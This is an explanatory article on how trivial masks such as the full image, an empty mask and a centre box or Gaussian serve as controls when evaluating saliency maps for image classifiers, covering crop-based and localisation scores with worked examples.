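# Trivial masks as baselines in saliency evaluation: keeping everything, nothing or the centre of an image

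## Saliency maps, masks and the three trivial controls

A saliency map gives each pixel of an image a number showing how much that pixel mattered to the output of a machine-learning model. Researchers use these maps to explain models whose inner workings are hard to read, and they compare methods for making the maps by scoring the results on benchmarks. Some benchmarks also score a few trivial masks that explain nothing. One keeps the whole image, one keeps none of it, and one keeps a fixed region in the middle. Making them doesn't require looking at the image or the model. They serve as controls because, if one of them scores well, the score is measuring something besides explanation.

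The models are mostly image classifiers, which turn the pixel values of a picture into one number, the class score, for each category on a fixed list. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a network trained on 1.2 million photographs, with 1000 categories. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of class c is exp(score of c) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all classes. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever the input, and the list usually has no entry for "nothing here", so even a plain grey rectangle gets a full set of class probabilities.

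Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of one image by their influence on one class score. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, the size of a pixel's weight would be a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, with weights equal to the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. Their map shows the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel (in a colour image, the largest value among the colour channels). The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still explains that a bright pixel in a saliency map is one where a small change would most change the prediction.

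Fong and Vedaldi (2017) pointed out in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* that a linear classifier has the same derivative for every image. A saliency map based on the derivative therefore contains no information about the image it is supposed to explain. Their remedy was to delete regions of the image with a mask and record how the output changes.

### From a map to a masked image

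A mask gives each pixel a value from 0 (remove) to 1 (keep). Some methods, such as Fong and Vedaldi's, search for a mask directly. For other methods, an evaluator has to derive one from the saliency map, and different rules can produce quite different masks from the same map. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) sets a threshold and gives the value 1 to every pixel at or above it. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, keep the k highest-ranked pixels and turn the rest grey. For scores that need a rectangle, Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, threshold the map at its average value, take the largest connected patch that remains, and draw the tightest box around it.

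Multiplying an image x by a mask m, pixel by pixel, gives the masked-in image, x · m, which keeps only the mask's region. The masked-out image, x · (1 − m), keeps everything else. If the mask covers a dog on a lawn, the masked-in image shows only the dog, and the masked-out image shows the lawn with a dog-shaped hole.

Something has to go into the hole, since a classifier needs a value at every pixel. Plain multiplication leaves zeros. Fong and Vedaldi considered three other fills:

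- a constant colour: m · x + (1 − m) · (an average colour);
- noise: m · x + (1 − m) · (random Gaussian values);
- blur: each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its surroundings.

Later designs fill the removed parts of the image in more elaborate ways. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture of a blurred copy of the image and a heavily distorted one, because blur alone leaves colours and textures that a classifier might still use.

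The choice of fill can change which saliency method scores best, even with the same model and images. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) scored a range of saliency methods on a standard ImageNet classifier with 11 different fills. The ranking of the methods changed with the fill under deletion, a score that removes pixels in the order the map ranks them and tracks how the output falls. Even for a linear classifier, the best order of removal depends on pixel value times weight when removal sets pixels to zero, but only on the weight when removal adds random noise.

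The outline of a mask can also carry information. Gupta and colleagues took a photograph of a bird that their network labelled correctly with a probability of at least 0.99, and as "frog" with a probability of at most 0.00001. They then searched for a mask that would favour "frog". As they restored pixels from the bird photograph to a grey image in the order given by that mask, the probability of "frog" averaged about 0.71. A masked image that keeps its label is therefore weaker evidence for a saliency map than it seems, because a suitable mask can sometimes produce a wrong label from the same picture.

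### Two kinds of score

Scores for saliency maps fall into two families, which Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) call localisation and faithfulness in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*.

Localisation scores compare the map with a box or outline that people have drawn around the object. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) deals with a neighbouring field, in which maps predict where people look in a picture and are compared with recorded eye fixations. For boxes and outlines, the usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both regions cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for regions that do not overlap. Many benchmarks count a predicted box as correct when its IoU with an annotated box is above 0.5.

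Faithfulness scores measure how the classifier's output changes when the image is altered, so they need no human annotation. If the map highlights the evidence the classifier uses, the class probability should stay high for the masked-in image and fall for the masked-out image. Deletion and its reverse, insertion, are both faithfulness scores. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds pixels in decreasing order of importance.

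Localisation and faithfulness scores can disagree about the same map, and sometimes they should. Picard and colleagues discuss a well-known example in which a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A faithful map would mark the snow and therefore have a very low IoU with a box around the dog. Localisation scores thus favour maps that mark the object, whether or not the model used it. Faithfulness scores do depend on the model's outputs, but often for unusual images. In the same experiments, about 80% of the insertion score, on average, came from images unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

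### The three masks

*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) includes two trivial masks, a "Max box" spanning the whole image and a "Center box". In 2020, Phang and colleagues put both of these and the mask that keeps nothing into one table.

The keep-everything mask is 1 at every pixel, so it removes no information. Its masked-in image is the original photograph, and the class probability cannot change. Its masked-out image is pure fill, on which the probability of the right class will usually collapse. Those are the two results a faithfulness score looks for, and this mask gets both without singling out a single pixel. What it tests is whether a score charges anything for size. (Fake-CAM, an almost full mask, later made this point against two popular scores.)

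Whether keeping everything scores better than keeping nothing depends heavily on the penalty for mask size. Fong and Vedaldi's "preservation game" looks for the mask that minimises λ times the sum of the mask values, minus the class probability on the masked-in image. Here λ is the penalty for each pixel kept, and a lower score is better. For an image of N pixels, keep-everything scores λN − p, where p is the probability on the full photograph, and keep-nothing scores −q, where q is the probability on pure fill. Keep-everything therefore has the lower score whenever p − q is greater than λN. With no penalty, it beats keep-nothing on any image that gets a higher class probability than the fill, and with a high enough penalty, keep-nothing always wins. Phang and colleagues warn that without a penalty on size, their mask-drawing network may also learn to mask in, or mask out, the entire image.

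The keep-nothing mask is 0 everywhere, so it removes all the information in the picture. It should ideally get the worst possible score, but a metric that strongly rewards small masks can raise its score, and so can the fill that replaces the removed pixels. Picard and colleagues gave their classifier images made only of fill, which look empty to a person, and found that it predicted classes confidently for most of the fills they tried.

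A mask that keeps only part of an image can score higher than one that keeps everything, so the keep-everything and keep-nothing masks are better read as reference levels than as the two ends of the scale. In an example from *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019), the best region covering about 15% of the image gets a higher class score than the entire image, presumably because the rest of the image counted as evidence against the class.

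The centre mask keeps a fixed region in the middle, often half of the image area. Evaluators choose its size and position before seeing any image, so it tests how much a score depends on size and position. Photographers tend to put the subject near the middle, so the mask often covers it. When a score requires a ranking of pixels, evaluators use a graded version called the centre map, which is highest in the middle and falls off towards the edges, usually as a Gaussian.

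Each of the three trivial masks is the same for two classifiers that rely on quite different evidence in the same photograph, so it cannot explain what either of them did. Its score must therefore reflect something else, such as size, position or the make-up of the dataset. The same reasoning applies to other controls that ignore the model, such as the random rankings and the edge detector that *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats as a lower bound for every real method.

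A centre mask can correctly mark the evidence a classifier uses if the classifier relies on the objects and the objects are in the middle of the image. But the mask would mark the same place for a classifier that used the corners, so when it is right, we learn about the photographs rather than the classifier.

### A worked example

For example, an image divided into a grid of 12 by 12 squares might have an object of 6 by 6 squares exactly in the middle. Keep-everything covers all 144 squares, 36 of which belong to the object, so its IoU is 36/144 = 0.25. Keep-nothing doesn't overlap the object, so its IoU is 0. A centre mask of 8 by 8 squares contains the whole object, so its IoU is 36/64 ≈ 0.56, which counts as correct under the 0.5 rule.

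If the object is in a corner instead, keep-everything still gets 0.25, since its IoU is the object's share of the image. The centre mask overlaps the object in only a 4 by 4 patch. Together they cover 36 + 64 − 16 = 84 squares, so the centre mask's IoU falls to 16/84 = 0.19.

| Mask | IoU, object in the middle | IoU, object in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Keep nothing | 0 | 0 |
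| Centre, 8 by 8 | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The mask and the formula are the same in both columns. Suppose 80% of the images in a dataset are of the first kind and 20% are of the second. The centre mask then passes the test on 80% of the images because of where the objects are.

### How to read a high control score

A high score for a control does not by itself prove that the metric is broken. The dataset may be the cause, and the same metric might work well on other images. Real methods should be judged by how far they exceed the control. On the imaginary dataset above, a method that passes on 82% of the images scores only 2 points higher than a control that ignores what is in them, although 82% seems respectable on its own.

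Gupta and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the dataset from that of the metric. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, a centred Gaussian reached an insertion score of 0.74, equal to their own method and just behind the 0.75 of Phang and colleagues' method. On the saliency metric, a score based on cropping where lower is better, it got −0.97 and beat their own method's −0.90. They then rebuilt the dataset from corner crops, so that objects were no longer centred. The Gaussian's score on the saliency metric rose to 0.458, by far the worst figure in the table, where nearly every other entry was −0.25. They concluded that its earlier success probably came from the position of the objects.

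That seems right for the saliency metric, but the insertion scores support it less strongly. The Gaussian's score fell only from 0.74 to 0.62, about as much as a random map's (0.45 to 0.35), and it still beat three of the five real methods in the table. Part of the reason may be that the crops were large. Each took 180 of the 256 pixels on a side, so it still contained the midpoint of the original photograph, about 70% of the way across.

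Small margins between saliency methods and trivial controls are still a problem. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of heatmaps for models that detect AI-generated images, includes a centre control in one of its tests. The control had an estimated effect of +1.412, compared with +0.999 for occlusion, a saliency method that covers parts of the image and records how the model's output changes. Both uncertainty intervals included zero, and the evidence on that task did not distinguish the methods from a random map.

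## The crop-based saliency metric and its full-image and centre boxes

Piotr Dabkowski and Yarin Gal introduced the saliency metric (SM) in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* and reported scores for the full-image box and the half-area centre box alongside it. The centre box scored much closer to the actual saliency methods than the full-image box did, almost entirely because it is smaller.

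### From two regions to one formula

Dabkowski and Gal started from two definitions of the part of an image that matters to a classifier. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part that allows a confident classification on its own, and the smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents one. In a photograph of seals, the sufficient region was a small patch showing part of one seal's face, with whiskers. The classifier was over 90% confident that the patch showed a seal, although a person would have found it hard to tell. The destroying region was much larger and covered all the evidence for seals. Ideally, a saliency map's region would work well as both a sufficient and a destroying region, but SM tests only whether it is small and sufficient.

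Testing whether part of an image is sufficient for classification requires removing the rest. If this is done with a mask, both the fill and the outline can mislead the classifier. Dabkowski and Gal made a finely detailed mask that altered a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly, and the classifier no longer recognised the cat. They therefore based their score on cropping the image instead of masking it. A rectangular crop is defined by only four numbers, which leaves little room for a pattern that fools the classifier.

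To compute SM, an evaluator draws the tightest rectangle that contains the whole salient region, stretches it to the classifier's input size without keeping its proportions, and records the probability p of the class in question. If a is the crop's share of the image area, then

SM = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p),

with natural logarithms. Lower is better. The first term rewards a small crop and the second rewards one that the classifier still recognises. Dabkowski and Gal interpreted the result as the concentration of information in the crop.

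### The trade between size and probability

For any crop above the 5% floor, SM is log(a/p). Halving the area lowers the score by log 2, about 0.693, and halving the probability raises it by the same amount. A smaller crop therefore improves the score unless the class probability falls by at least the same factor as the area. The figures below are calculated from this formula.

| Crop's share of the image | Class probability | SM |
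|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.90 | −0.59 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.30 | −1.79 |
| 1% | 0.30 | −1.79 |

A 5% crop with a class probability of 0.30 scores far better than the full photograph at 0.90. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of a sufficient region, which requires a confident classification. The definition doesn't specify how much confidence can be lost for a given reduction in size, and the one-to-one rate comes from the formula alone.

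Shrinking the crop from 5% to 1% doesn't change the area term, because of the floor. Dabkowski and Gal added the floor to prevent instabilities at very small areas. For example, one pixel in an image of 224 by 224 pixels has a log area of −10.8. A classifier with 1000 classes that got no useful information from the pixel might give the right class a probability of 0.001, which adds 6.9 to the score. Without the floor, the pixel would score −3.9. This is lower, and therefore better, than the −3.0 for a 5% crop that the classifier recognised with certainty. With the floor, the pixel scores +3.9.

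The floor also makes −3.0 the best possible score. There is no worst score, because p can be arbitrarily close to zero, so a few badly misclassified photographs can strongly affect an average.

### The ImageNet scores

Dabkowski and Gal's saliency method trains a second network, the masking model, to draw a mask in a single pass. It can process more than a hundred images per second. They compared it with two older methods on the ImageNet validation images, using GoogLeNet, a classifier from 2014. The older methods were the gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues and excitation backprop, which passes a signal for the class back down through the network's layers as probabilities. They also scored the boxes that human annotators drew around the objects, averaging over the boxes when an image had several.

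| Box or method | SM | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated boxes | 0.284 | 0% |
| Masking model | 0.318 | 36.9% |
| Excitation backprop | 0.415 | 39.0% |
| Gradients | 0.451 | 41.7% |
| Centre box | 0.645 | 46.3% |
| Full image | 1.366 | 59.7% |

All three real methods beat both trivial boxes, and the masking model came close to the annotated boxes. Dabkowski and Gal took this as evidence that the model's boxes are about as interpretable as human ones. But the model's training had favoured a good SM. Its objective included penalties on the average mask value and on the negative log of the class probability for the masked-in image, and both have close counterparts in the SM formula. Phang and colleagues later noticed a similar effect when a model trained only to keep the masked-in probability high did especially well on SM.

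The centre box closes two thirds of the gap between the full image's score (1.366) and that of the annotated boxes (0.284). The gradient map, which unlike the centre box depends on the photograph and the classifier, improves on it by only 0.194.

### Where the centre box's gain comes from

For a fixed box, the size term log(a) is the same in every image, so the box's average score is exactly that term plus the average classification term, −log(p). The full image has a = 1 and log(a) = 0, so its SM is the average of −log(p), which is GoogLeNet's ordinary classification loss. The centre box has a = 0.5, which gives a size term of −0.693. Since its SM is 0.645, its classification term must be 0.645 + 0.693 = 1.338, compared with 1.366 for the full image.

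Of the 0.721 that the centre box gains, 0.693 comes from covering half the area and 0.028 from better classification. Dabkowski and Gal did not publish this split, which is calculated from their figures, but they did remark that GoogLeNet's loss was slightly lower on the centre box. The geometric mean probability of the correct class rises from about 25.5% to 26.2%. Any half-size box that left the classifier's probabilities unchanged would have achieved about 96% of the gain. Calculating the same split for the gradient map or the masking model would require knowing how large their crops were.

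Discarding half of a photograph did no harm, partly because the subject is often in the middle. Magnification may also have helped, since stretching the centre box back to full size makes everything in it about 1.4 times as wide and as tall. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019), a ResNet-50 network trained on inputs 224 pixels wide classified 77.0% of the ImageNet validation images correctly at that size and 78.3% at 320 pixels. Objects had looked larger in the training crops than in the test images, and the larger input reduced the mismatch. If GoogLeNet had a similar mismatch, the enlargement could have made up for the information lost at the borders.

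The small improvement did not carry over to another classifier. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018), Chang and colleagues scored the same two boxes with a ResNet and got 1.029 for the full image and 0.414 for the centre box. The score improved by 0.615, which is less than the size discount, so classification got worse by 0.078. The centre box still scored much better than the full image, and it also beat three established saliency methods: gradients (0.577), deconvolution (0.627) and Grad-CAM (0.433).

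A well-chosen crop can help a classifier much more than this. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested several classifiers on 324 views of each photograph, at 36 scales and nine positions. ResNet-50 classified 75.75% of the ImageNet images correctly with the standard crop, and 96.78% when one correct answer among the 324 views was enough. The second figure is generous, since random guessing would reach 32.4% by the same rule. The probability term in SM could still considerably reward a map that finds the right part of the image, although the fixed centre box gained almost nothing from it.

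The annotated boxes are the natural reference in the 2017 table, but a method can do better than they do on SM. In Chang and colleagues' comparison the boxes scored 0.392, well behind the masking model of Dabkowski and Gal (0.076) and the best version of Chang and colleagues' own method (−0.021). People draw boxes around whole objects, but a classifier can often recognise an object from a part of it. *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) criticises SM for penalising a map that marks an entire dog and preferring one that marks only the face. It proposes instead measuring the share of the map's total saliency that lies inside the annotated box. On that measure, a uniform map over the full image would score only the fraction of the image that the box covers, so marking the whole image is penalised. However, a map with a single bright pixel anywhere on the dog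 would get a perfect score.

### Localisation error and the size of objects

Localisation error, the second score in the 2017 table, does not involve the classifier once the box is drawn. Dabkowski and Gal gave the masking model the true label, thresholded its map at 0.5 and drew the tightest rectangle around what was left. This box then had to meet the 0.5 overlap rule with at least one annotated box. There was often more than one chance to match, because annotators had boxed every instance of the labelled class in each validation image, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

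The full-image box's IoU with an annotated box is the fraction of the image that the annotated box covers. The full-image box is therefore correct exactly when some annotated box covers more than half of the image. Its error of 59.7% is the fraction of images with no annotated box that large.

This error depends on the photographs and the annotations, so Chang and colleagues got the same 59.7% with a different classifier. It can change a great deal on a different set of photographs. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, used 2,000 ImageNet images that their classifier had labelled correctly. Their table gives an error of 39.7% for the full-image box (the text gives 38.56%). The error is presumably lower because images that are easy to classify tend to have larger objects. Both figures are better than the 41.9% for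 occlusion, a real saliency method, in the same table.

The centre box's IoU also depends on the object box's position and shape. In the simplest case, the object box has the same centre and proportions as the frame and fills a share b of it. If b is less than half, the object box lies inside the centre box and the IoU is b/0.5 = 2b. If b is more than half, the object box contains the centre box and the IoU is 0.5/b.

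| Object's share of the frame | IoU with the full-image box | IoU with the centre box |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The centre box therefore matches concentric objects that fill more than a quarter of the frame but not all of it. An object that fills the frame gives an IoU of exactly 0.5, which fails. The full-image box matches only objects that fill more than half of the frame, so the centre box matches a wider range of sizes, provided that the object is roughly centred.

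An object box that covers a quarter of the frame or less can't match the centre box, wherever it is, because an IoU can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger. On ImageNet, the centre box was correct on 53.7% of the images and the full-image box on 40.3%. So at least 13.4% of the images have an object box that fills between a quarter and a half of the frame and lies close enough to the middle to match the centre box.

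The centre box can fail even when an object box is the right size and exactly in the middle, because their shapes may differ. An object box that spans the full width of the image but only 30% of its height has an IoU of 0.36 with the centre box. Position matters less for large objects, which cannot be far from the middle of a photograph that contains all of them. An object box with half the frame's area and the same proportions still has an IoU of 0.66 with the centre box when it is against the left edge. The centre box fails only when the object box is close to a corner, and in the corner itself the IoU is 0.46. Some of the centre box's success therefore comes from large objects, and would remain even if photographers did not aim at their subjects.

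### Methods that lost to the centre box

The centre box had an error of 46.3% in Dabkowski and Gal's comparison, lower than two published saliency methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the class score backwards through the network layer by layer, had an error of 57.8%. Class activation mapping (CAM), which adds up the network's last feature maps using the weights for the class, had an error of 48.1%. Dabkowski and Gal noted this result and attributed it to the large, dominant object in the centre of many ImageNet photographs.

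The error rates for the older methods come from Fong and Vedaldi. The centre box would have beaten five of the ten methods in their table, including three not yet mentioned: Grad-CAM (47.5%), occlusion (48.6%) and a contrastive version of excitation backprop (57.0%).

Some of the other five methods rank where they do because of the rule for turning a map into a box. Fong and Vedaldi tried three thresholding rules and tuned the threshold for each on separate images. With a threshold on the map's values, the gradient method's error was 46.0%, almost the same as the centre box's. With a threshold set relative to the map's mean, it was 41.7%, the figure that Dabkowski and Gal used. The same change reduced the error of guided backprop, a variant of the gradient method, from 50.2% to 42.0%, which moved it from worse than the centre box to better. The published comparison therefore shows the older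 methods at or near their best, while the centre box needs no thresholding rule.

A method can score worse than the centre box and still explain the classifier well. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced excitation backprop in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), had warned that this test favours maps that cover the whole dominant object. Their contrastive version usually marks only the object's most distinctive part, and its error was 57.0%, compared with 38.7% for the plain version. If the classifier relies on that part, the contrastive map scores worse because it is specific.

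### What the reviewers doubted

The published NeurIPS reviews of the 2017 paper *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* contain early objections to both scores. One reviewer called the paper borderline and asked for a discussion of the limits of its measures. The reviewer's objection to localisation was that a classifier may rely on the context around an object, as in the problem of the husky in the snow.

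The reviewer objected that SM stretches the crop, which changes its proportions and might make an object harder to recognise. The score also favours small regions, which need the most enlargement. A square crop at the 5% floor is 50 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, and the evaluator has to enlarge it about 4.5 times. The reviewer wrote that convolutional networks handle changes in an object's position fairly well, but have to learn to handle changes in scale, and that there are probably limits to how well they can.

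The reviewer still objected after Dabkowski and Gal replied, saying that the dependence on scale was strongly limiting because it ruled out classifiers still in training and other kinds of data, such as spectrograms. The reviewer also argued that a method for "black boxes" should not have to assume so much about how they work inside. In the published paper, Dabkowski and Gal say only that ignoring the crop's proportions seems to work well in practice.

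Another reviewer asked what would happen with small objects, and why some of the methods in the localisation table were missing from the SM table. None of the three reviewers mentioned the centre box.

### Later use of the two scores

The numbers in the 2017 table come from an old classifier and are mainly of historical interest, but both scores stayed in use after it. Zolna and colleagues left SM out of *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) and compared methods on localisation, reaching an error of 36.1%. Dabkowski and Gal's best result was 36.7%, from a masking model trained with ResNet-50. Zolna and colleagues had tuned their size penalty so that the masks marked about half of the pixels in each image, which is also the area of the centre box.

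SM has stayed in use, though not always with the same controls. Phang and colleagues scored all three trivial masks on it in 2020, but Agarwal and Nguyen used a random map as their baseline for SM and kept the full-image box for localisation. A random map is a weaker control for SM because it does not favour the middle of the image.

*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) used SM as a stand-in for explanation quality when testing changes to LIME, but included no trivial box for comparison. LIME hides random patches of an image and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses. The modified versions fill those patches with realistic content from an inpainting network instead of a flat colour. On 100 ImageNet images, the best modified version averaged −1.816 and standard LIME −1.625. Crops 17% smaller would produce this difference of 0.191 with no change in class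 probability, so the averages alone can't show whether the improvement came from smaller crops or higher class probability.

These scores are far lower than anything in the 2017 table, partly because Lindl and colleagues tried 20 thresholds for each image and kept the one with the lowest SM. They also scored the class that the classifier itself ranked first, which tends to have a higher probability than the annotated class. A single centre box would therefore be an unfairly weak control. A closer match would be to try 20 central boxes of different sizes and keep the one with the lowest SM for each image.

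## The centre Gaussian in weakly supervised object localisation

In weakly supervised object localisation, a model learns from image labels such as "duck" and must then find the full extent of the object in new images. This saves people from drawing boxes around the objects in the training data. Most methods train a classifier, compute a saliency map for the labelled class, and threshold the map to get a region or a box. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), Choe, Oh and colleagues re-tested six such methods alongside a centre Gaussian, which is the same map for every image. The oldest method, class activation mapping (CAM), beat the centre Gaussian by 9 to 13 points, depending on the dataset. Averaged over three networks, none of the five newer methods beat CAM by more than 2 points on any dataset.

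### Why image labels may not be enough

CAM uses a classifier that scores each position on a coarse grid and averages these scores to get the class score for the whole image. Training compares only the average with the label, and the grid of scores then serves as the map. Choe and colleagues treat each score as an estimate of the probability that the image has the label, given the small patch at that position. They illustrate the problem with a duck:

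| Patch | Part of the duck? | Probability of "duck" |
|---|---|---|
| Head | yes | 0.8 |
| Body | yes | 0.7 |
| Water | no | 0.4 |
| Feet | yes | 0.3 |
| Dirt | no | 0.1 |

A threshold of 0.35 wrongly includes the water and leaves out the feet. Lowering it to 0.3 recovers the feet but keeps the water, and raising it above 0.4 removes the water but still misses the feet. Choe and colleagues prove that a perfect threshold exists only if every kind of object patch has at least as high a probability as every kind of background patch. They call the task ill-posed because image labels alone do not guarantee this condition.

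Different training images could help. By Bayes' rule,

p(duck | feet) / p(duck | water) = [p(feet | duck) / p(water | duck)] × [p(water) / p(feet)].

Adding pictures of water without ducks makes water more common overall, which raises the ratio. So does adding pictures of ducks with visible feet.

Choe and colleagues conclude that no weakly supervised method can get such cases right, but their proof covers only methods that threshold this probability. A method could also use other information, such as features from a network that has learned from other images which regions belong together.

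### How the reported progress came about

CAM tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, such as the duck's head. Later methods tried to spread the map over the rest. Hide-and-Seek (HaS), for example, hides random patches of the training images, and ACoL erases the highest-scoring region so that a second branch of the network has to use other evidence. The best published results rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

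An image counts as correct in these percentages only if the classifier also names the right class, so a better classifier raises them even if the boxes stay the same. The newer methods also have extra settings, such as how much to erase, and finding good values requires some knowledge of where the objects are. Some researchers tuned their settings on the test set, and the HaS paper describes choosing a threshold by looking at a few results. Choe and colleagues regard such tuning as hidden use of the location information that the methods are supposed to do without.

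Another problem was the threshold, which several papers fixed at about 0.2 of the map's maximum. In one photograph of a duck, the best threshold was 0.15 for CAM (IoU 0.73), 0.25 for HaS (0.86) and 0.35 for ACoL (0.66). ACoL's map covered more of the body than CAM's, but its best box was worse. A fixed threshold favours maps whose values suit it, so a method can seem to improve without ranking the pixels any better.

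### The protocol and its two scores

Choe and colleagues gave every method the same amount of location information. Each dataset has a large training set with image labels only, a small held-out set with boxes or outlines, and a test set. For each combination of method, network and dataset, they drew 30 random settings, trained a model with each, and kept the model that did best on the held-out images. This took about 9,000 GPU hours.

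ImageNet and CUB have annotated boxes. For these datasets, the score is the best box accuracy over all thresholds, MaxBoxAcc:

1. Rescale each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1.
2. Keep the pixels with a value of at least τ, and draw the tightest box around the largest connected patch.
3. Count the image as correct if this box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with an annotated box.
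4. Compute the share of correct images for every τ, and report the highest share.

Each method uses one threshold for all images in a dataset, the one that gives it the highest score. That threshold is chosen using the test annotations, so the score is a best case.

OpenImages, the third dataset, has object outlines, which allow a score for individual pixels. Precision at τ is the share of the kept pixels that belong to an object, and recall is the share of all object pixels that the threshold keeps. Both pool the pixels of all the test images. As the threshold falls through the values τ₁, τ₂ and so on, recall rises, and pixel average precision (PxAP) is

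PxAP = Σ precision(τₗ) × [recall(τₗ) − recall(τₗ₋₁)].

Suppose that four pixels have the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and that the first and third belong to the object. At a threshold of 0.9, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. Recall does not rise again until the threshold falls to 0.5, when it reaches 1 with a precision of 2/3. PxAP is therefore 1 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.83.

Thresholding a centre Gaussian leaves a disc in the middle of the image, and the tightest box around the disc is a square. A wider Gaussian produces the same squares at different thresholds, so its width does not affect MaxBoxAcc. The width does not affect PxAP either, because PxAP depends only on how the pixels are ranked. The control's MaxBoxAcc is in effect the accuracy of the best single centred square for the whole dataset. The control needs no training, but the test annotations are used to choose the size of the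 square.

### The scores

The figures below are percentages, averaged over three networks (VGG, Inception and ResNet-50). The few-shot baseline is a network that learns to mark objects from the boxes and outlines in the held-out set. The other methods use that set only to choose settings.

| Method | ImageNet, MaxBoxAcc | CUB, MaxBoxAcc | OpenImages, PxAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre Gaussian | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
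| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best of the six methods | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Few-shot baseline | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

The extended version of the paper, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), replaced MaxBoxAcc with MaxBoxAccV2, which averages the accuracy at IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and considers every connected patch instead of only the largest. It also scored CUB by pixels and averaged PxAP over classes. With these changes, CAM led the centre Gaussian by 13.5 points on ImageNet, 14.9 on CUB and 13.8 on OpenImages. On ImageNet, the centre Gaussian scored 3.6 points lower than in the first version and CAM only 1.1 points lower, probably because a square of one fixed size rarely fits an object closely enough for an IoU of 0.7.

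The few-shot baseline still outperformed the weakly supervised methods on average after Choe and colleagues set aside a fifth of its annotated images for tuning. On CUB and OpenImages, it needed only one annotated image per class to outperform CAM. All the CUB images show birds, so one image for each of the 200 species provides 200 examples of the same kind of object.

### Methods below the centre Gaussian

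Several trained models scored below the centre Gaussian with particular networks. On CUB with Inception, HaS reached 57.7% and ACoL 59.5%, compared with 59.7% for the Gaussian, though ACoL's deficit is too small to mean much. GC-Net predicts a shape, such as a rectangle or an ellipse, instead of a map. On ImageNet with Inception, it scored 48.3% under MaxBoxAccV2, just below the Gaussian's 48.9%, but its average over the three networks was higher.

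The extended version also tested gradient-based saliency methods on OpenImages, where the centre Gaussian scored 46.7. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient map over noisy copies of the image, scored 39.6 with ResNet-50, but 49.1 with VGG and 48.3 with Inception. A variant based on guided backprop scored below the centre Gaussian with two of the three networks. The plain gradient map scored about 55, clearly better than the centre Gaussian. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph, was also clearly better.

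CAM's lead over the centre Gaussian is less secure than the main table suggests. *F-CAM* (2021) re-ran CAM on CUB under the same protocol and found an average lead of 4.2 points instead of 9.1. CAM scored 61.6% with VGG, compared with 71.1% in Choe and colleagues' results, and 58.8% with Inception, which is below the centre Gaussian. *F-CAM* describes the centre Gaussian as a lower bound that requires no training, but trained models can score below it.

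Low scores on CUB may partly reflect which image regions the classifiers use. Choe and colleagues suspect that the classifiers use only parts of the birds, because every image in the dataset contains a bird.

### What the control shows about each dataset

The centre Gaussian scores 52.5% on ImageNet, close to the 53.7% of Dabkowski and Gal's half-area centre box. Under the 0.5 IoU rule, this means that just over half of the test images have an annotated box that lies near the middle and has between half and twice the area of one fixed square. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured object size and position directly from ImageNet's validation boxes. Most object centres were close to the middle of the image, very few were in the corners, and the boxes covered about half of the image on average. But classes differed considerably. "Toyshop" had the largest and most central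 boxes, "balance beam" the smallest, and "volleyball" the least central.

On CUB, one centred square is correct even more often, on 59.7% of the images. Sabaghi and Oramas (2026) note in *TriLite* that most of the photographs are close-ups, which leaves less room for the birds to vary in size and position.

The 45.8 on OpenImages is harder to interpret. A map that ranks pixels at random has a precision, and therefore a PxAP, about equal to the share of pixels that belong to objects. Large objects therefore raise the score of any map, wherever the objects are, and *F-CAM* treats OpenImages as a dataset of large objects. Choe and colleagues' tables include no random map, so they do not show how much of the 45.8 comes from position.

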